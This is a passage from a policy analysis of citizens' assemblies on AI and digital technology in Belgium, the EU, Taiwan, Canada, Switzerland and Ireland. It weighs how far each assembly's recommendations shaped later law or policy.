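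A milder version of the charge is fair. The members kept returning to economic power but found they did not know enough to say much about it. One of them said politicians should inform citizens better on such matters. The organisers shared that responsibility, because they had let the members choose their own themes and could have found experts to match. A trade unionist or a specialist in competition law might have helped the members turn their worry about monopolies into a proposal that a government could accept or reject.

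The study has other limits. In Belgium, the researchers could follow only the French-speaking working groups, although 35 of the 60 members spoke Dutch. They think this mattered little, because many sessions brought everyone together with interpretation and similar arguments came up in both languages. No comparison group heard different speakers, so they cannot show that other experts would have led the members to other conclusions. They also do not trace the nine Belgian messages through later policy, so the study leaves open whether the government ignored them.

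Two years before the study appeared, Maarten Demarsin, who worked on the panel for the Belgian presidency, told the news site Democracy Technologies (2024) that the aim was "not to replace the role of legislators". He said it would be an "amazing success" if the findings were taken into account in the strategic agenda, or if a later presidency held its own assembly.

This is a fair answer to anyone who expected Belgium to turn the messages straight into law, but it does not address the complaint about the speakers, because legislators need balanced advice even when they are free to reject it.

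### Two panels in late 2026

The European Commission has continued to hold citizens' panels, which already resemble the EU-wide assembly that DemocracyNext proposes. The latest, on democratic resilience, ended on 22 November 2026. About 150 people from all 27 member states took part in three sessions and made 23 recommendations. The Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* lists AI among the main topics, along with safe social media and technological sovereignty (broadly, relying less on foreign technology).

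The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) describes four groups of recommendations. The group on "information and technology" covers reliable information, safer online spaces and media literacy. This suggests that, on technology, the members focused mainly on what people see online and less on who builds and owns AI.

The European Commission has made only a general promise to use the panel's recommendations. In *European Citizens’ Panel to deliver recommendations for strengthening EU democracy*, published three days before the panel ended, it said the results would "feed directly into" its work on democracy. That work builds on the European Democracy Shield, an initiative the Commission presented in November 2025. Neither of the two announcements gives a date for a reply or commits the Commission to explaining which recommendations it rejects. Henna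 Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and democracy, said the recommendations "reinforce our commitment" to democratic trust and safer online spaces. The Commission had similarly used the virtual worlds recommendations to support what it was already doing.

The other case is closer to the local assemblies that Verhulst and Chwalisz have in mind. The Brussels region runs a citizens' assembly on climate that takes up a new theme each cycle, and its fourth is about responsible digital technology. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, reported that about 65 residents would take part, starting on 10 October 2026. FARI, an AI institute run by the city's two main universities, is one of the expert bodies advising the assembly.

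The members are looking at the environmental cost of digital equipment, the use of data and AI, and the risk of depending on technology companies. They are also discussing access to digital services, since 40% of Brussels residents aged 16 to 74 are digitally vulnerable, meaning they could struggle to use these services. These questions are more manageable than the future of AI in Europe, and a regional government can act on some of them through its own services and purchases. The experts come from research, government, business and civil society, a wider mix than the Belgian panel had.

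The assembly will deliver its recommendations to the Brussels government in February 2027. Hannaert doesn't mention a deadline for a reply or a commitment to answer each recommendation.

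## What happened in Taiwan, Canada, Switzerland and Ireland?

Taiwan went furthest of the four. In March 2024 its government asked 447 people how large online platforms should deal with AI-generated falsehoods, and in July parliament passed an anti-fraud law that matches some of their answers. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, says the law's toughest provisions came from that deliberation, but the ministry's own report does not support this. In Canada, three assemblies proposed a regulator for online platforms, but a bill to create one lapsed in January 2025. A Swiss university published an assembly's proposals on AI in February 2026. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has twice recommended a national assembly on AI.

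### An afternoon online in Taiwan

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned the deliberation from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation. The university worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, whose method is deliberative polling. Participants answer the same survey before and after their discussions, and the main result is the change in their opinions. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they do not normally draft recommendations.

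The fullest official account is *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of less than 1%. They picked a group of respondents that matched the population on gender, age and place of residence. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in 44 groups, 12 of them for people who work in digital jobs.

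The group was also unrepresentative in education and computer use. About 88% had a college or graduate degree, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work. The organisers had aimed for roughly 54%, to match the workforce. An online event about AI, advertised by text message, probably attracts people who are already comfortable with technology.

Software ran the small groups of about ten people. It timed speeches, kept a queue of speakers, encouraged quieter members to talk and produced a live transcript. Tang says that "AI only facilitates", and that participants had to persuade the others at their table before an idea could go further. But *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, a website about Tang's work, adds that an AI system synthesised the proposals on the same day. This is more sensitive than timekeeping, because any summary of 44 conversations leaves out most of what people said.

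The event took one afternoon, compared with the benchmark of four full days. Participants had a briefing handbook, two short videos and a question session with experts. Their average score on a knowledge quiz rose by about half a question from the beginning to the end.

They had been asked whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. They mostly wanted both, with 85% saying platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information and 86% saying the government should. Nearly 90% thought platforms should require users to label AI-generated content. Support for most measures fell slightly after the discussions, so an ordinary opinion poll would have given the government much the same mandate. Support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell much further, from 83% to 56%, which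 is the best sign that the discussion made people reconsider.

### Did the participants write the anti-fraud law?

In an interview published by archive.tw (2025), Tang recalls reading proposals back to the participants, including requiring digital signatures on political advertisements and making platforms liable for losses caused by unsigned ones. Taiwan would slow connections to the servers of any foreign company that refused to accept liability. Tang says the government could show parliament a full set of measures by the end of the day. *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan* describes a similar package and says 85% of the assembly agreed with it.

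The ministry's report does not list liability for victims' losses or slower connections among the measures it polled. Its 85% figures are for other questions, about who is responsible and whether to fine platforms for misusing AI. A few weeks later, Tang presented three points of consensus to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and neither measure was among them. The transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, lists the three points as labels and sources for AI-generated content, temporary suspension of users who persistently deceive others, and watermarks or similar marks of origin.

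The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act appeared in the official gazette, 總統府公報, on 31 July 2024. The table shows the Act's rules for advertising platforms alongside the ministry's published results.

| Measure | In the ministry's results | In the act |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for AI-generated content | 90% support | Required for AI-generated or deepfake images of people in advertisements |
| Large fines for platforms | 86% support, for misuse of AI that harms information integrity | Up to NT$100 million (about US$3 million) for serious breaches of the fraud rules |
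| Checks on who places and pays for advertisements | Not polled, though the headline findings mention verification | Required |
| Liability for victims' losses | Not listed | Shared with the advertiser if a platform fails to act on an advertisement it knows is fraudulent |
| Slower connections for companies that do not comply | Not listed | Possible after a serious breach that the company fails to correct |
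| Suspension of AI systems that break integrity standards | 84% support | Absent |
| Disclosure of algorithms | 56% support | Absent |

Some of the 44 groups may still have proposed the two missing measures. According to the ministry's report, participants asked how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies, and whether fines might be smaller than the profits from breaking the rules. Slower connections would be a sensible answer to both questions, but the questions don't show that participants proposed this measure or that 85% of people endorsed it.

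The government was also working on fraud well before the deliberation. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024), a study of the country's response to foreign information manipulation, dates a "fundamental shift" of official priority towards fraud to 2022. By October 2023, platforms had to remove fraudulent investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice or pay a fine of NT$120,000 for each breach (Taipei Times, 2023). The 2024 act extended this approach.

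The cabinet approved its anti-fraud package on 9 May 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). That was less than seven weeks after the deliberation, which is quick for a 58-article law covering platforms, banks and telephone companies. Officials had probably drafted much of it already, though they could have added individual measures late.

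The rule on deepfake labels therefore reaches the third step of follow-up, and the ministry describes the draft law as in line with public expectations. The fourth step needs evidence that the government would otherwise have written a different law. So far the only evidence is the word of Tang, who was the responsible minister and now sits on DemocracyNext's advisory council. Cabinet drafts from before and after 23 March would be much better evidence.

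In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million under the act over two Facebook advertisements that did not disclose who was behind them, the first penalty of its kind, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A fine of NT$15 million over 23 more cases followed at the end of June (Taipei Times, 2025). The act left the cabinet to decide when the power to slow connections would take effect, and Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a law firm's guide from June 2025, notes that the ministry had yet to define a severe violation.

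Tang says deepfake impersonation scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. Other scam advertisements persisted, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs records that the Taipei city government complained twice that summer about Meta missing the 24-hour deadline. Even if the law caused the whole fall in deepfake scams, that would not show how much of the law came from the participants.

### Canada's regulator that never arrived

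Canada held the first modern citizens' assembly, in British Columbia in 2004. Its 160 members proposed a new voting system. In a referendum, the proposal narrowly missed the 60% that the provincial government required. The Canadian Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression applied the method to online platforms between 2020 and 2022. Peter MacLeod, who chaired them, describes the project in an essay in Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues' *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

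The three assemblies involved 90 Canadians, chosen by lottery to reflect the country's regions, ages, ethnic groups and incomes. They spent more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 67 hours each. That is more than twice as long as Britain's Citizens' Biometrics Council, and many times longer than the Taiwanese event. Because of the pandemic, the first assembly met in 32 online sessions across five time zones instead of the planned six days. Later assemblies combined online meetings with time together in Ottawa, which members much preferred.

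The first assembly dealt with harmful content such as hate speech, and the second with disinformation. The third brought back members of the earlier assemblies to review the results, and it unanimously endorsed 43 recommendations. Members could record their disagreements with the majority in minority reports, so the unanimity probably reflects real agreement.

Members' main proposals included two new institutions. An independent digital services regulator, modelled on those for finance and telecommunications, would enforce transparency rules and check that platforms obeyed Canadian law. A digital ombudsperson would investigate complaints from people harmed by platforms and mediate between users and companies. Members also wanted platforms to explain how their algorithms rank news and political content, and independent audits to check whether the algorithms amplify disinformation.

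In February 2024 the government introduced the Online Harms Act, which would have created a Digital Safety Commission to enforce its rules and a Digital Safety Ombudsperson to support users. MacLeod writes that the bill "drew heavily" on the first assembly. The bill closely resembles the assembly's proposals, particularly in including an ombudsperson, which is a less obvious idea than a regulator. But an expert commission co-chaired by a former chief justice had worked alongside the assemblies on the same problems. Without drafting records, it is hard to know whether ministers took their ideas from the citizens, the experts or other countries' laws.

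Parliament never passed the bill. In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, which ended all pending bills and left the next government to decide whether to start again. The bill stopped just short of the third step because ministers had proposed it but it had not become law. MacLeod mentions that policymakers acknowledged the need for several of the reforms but describes no formal reply to the recommendations, so the second step is only partly met.

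MacLeod concludes that assemblies need a formal link to the legislative process, or governments may sideline their work. This is good advice in general, but a formal link would not have saved this bill, because prorogation killed bills regardless of their origin. Moving faster would have helped more, since four years passed between the first assembly and the bill, and the government would have had time to finish if it had acted sooner.

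### Switzerland: careful selection, no commissioning authority

The Swiss assembly was the closest of the three to DemocracyNext's standard design. The AI Center at EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and funded it with Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, a charitable foundation. Demoscan, an association that specialises in selection by lottery, ran the sessions. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains the process in unusual detail.

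The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses across French-speaking Switzerland. 734 people at these addresses completed a survey on AI, and 177 of them volunteered for the assembly. A weighted draw then selected 40, balancing age, sex, education and political views. Balancing political views is valuable because an assembly can match the population on age and education and still lean heavily left or right. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), the members averaged 4.95. Of the volunteers, 49% had a university-level education, compared with 38% of the final group.

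The members met for four full days over two weekends in November 2025, which exactly meets the benchmark. They narrowed eight groups of issues to five, then wrote proposals for each, some addressed to society and others to politicians. The full assembly voted on which proposals to keep, but the report does not include the results. The report gives the total as 20 proposals, although the English version lists only 19.

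The members proposed that politicians create a federal office for AI to define and carry out a national strategy, and a separate body to audit whether organisations use AI ethically. They wanted a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and unemployment insurance that helps people move into new careers. They also wanted stronger copyright, including a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work, and a federal task force against cybercrime.

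Taiwan's participants wanted labels on AI-generated content, whereas the Swiss members proposed a label for content made by people, perhaps called "Swiss valid" and secured by a digital signature. Labelling human work might prove more practical as AI-generated material becomes the norm, because honest creators have a reason to apply for a label, while fraudsters have no reason to admit using AI. The Swiss members also asked for more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people would keep meeting in an "all-AI" world.

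In the survey, respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Preventing unemployment and supporting workers received only 9% of the answers, compared with 36% for privacy. The assembly nevertheless made work one of its five issues. The four days of deliberation may have changed the members' priorities, or people who care about jobs may have been more willing to volunteer. Comparing the 40 members' own survey answers with their later views would help to distinguish between these explanations.

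The choice of experts is the weak point. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, one of the organisers, gave the introductory talk on AI, which covered open models and Swiss initiatives, and spoke again on the second day. The members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, and their examples included EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to build. They may well have reached this view anyway, since 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while 10% trusted technology companies to do so. In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they can judge whether a speaker seems fair more easily than they can notice which speakers are missing. An outside expert could have given the same introduction without the conflict of interest.

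Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, spoke to the assembly on its first day, but no public authority had asked the question or promised to respond. The report offers the assembly's proposals as a basis for "academic, institutional and political reflection", and according to the report, the organisers will explore how to bring them into future debates. That is at most the first step of follow-up, and the report records no official response.

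A federal AI office or a levy on job losses would need action by the federal government, and this assembly represented only the French-speaking part of the country. Cantons and towns could carry out some of the other proposals, such as public courses on AI or support for local clubs. If a canton had commissioned the assembly, it could have asked for more proposals like these.

### Ireland's proposal

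A citizens' assembly on AI in Ireland could have the authority that has been missing. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that the parliament's joint committee on AI included an assembly among the 85 recommendations of its first interim report. The committee repeated the recommendation in a second report on 9 June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, cited an IMF estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs, and research showing that children as young as 13 worry about it.

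Geoghegan's party is in the governing coalition, but he was speaking for the committee's proposal, and he did not say in his statement that the government had agreed to it. The four steps do not apply yet because there are no citizens' recommendations to follow up.

The proposal matters because Irish governments have acted on assemblies before, on much more divisive subjects. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians backed same-sex marriage in 2013, and voters approved it two years later. In 2017 a citizens' assembly recommended that Ireland relax its near-total ban on abortion, and a 2018 referendum made that possible. But in March 2024 voters rejected two constitutional amendments on family and care. An assembly on gender equality had considered both subjects, though the government had changed the wording.

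The marriage and abortion cases required changes to the constitution, which only a referendum can make, so the government had to put a clear question to the public and accept the result. AI will probably not force a referendum in this way, because most decisions about it need ordinary laws, budgets or instructions to public bodies, which a government can quietly postpone. The EU also makes much of the law on AI.

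An Irish assembly would therefore test whether Ireland still acts on citizens' recommendations when no referendum forces a decision. Much would depend on how the question is worded. Geoghegan wants the assembly to cover AI as well as "Digitalisation and Technology", which is even broader than the brief that led Belgium's panel to produce such general messages. A narrower question, such as one about AI in Irish schools or hospitals, would give ministers recommendations they could accept or refuse.
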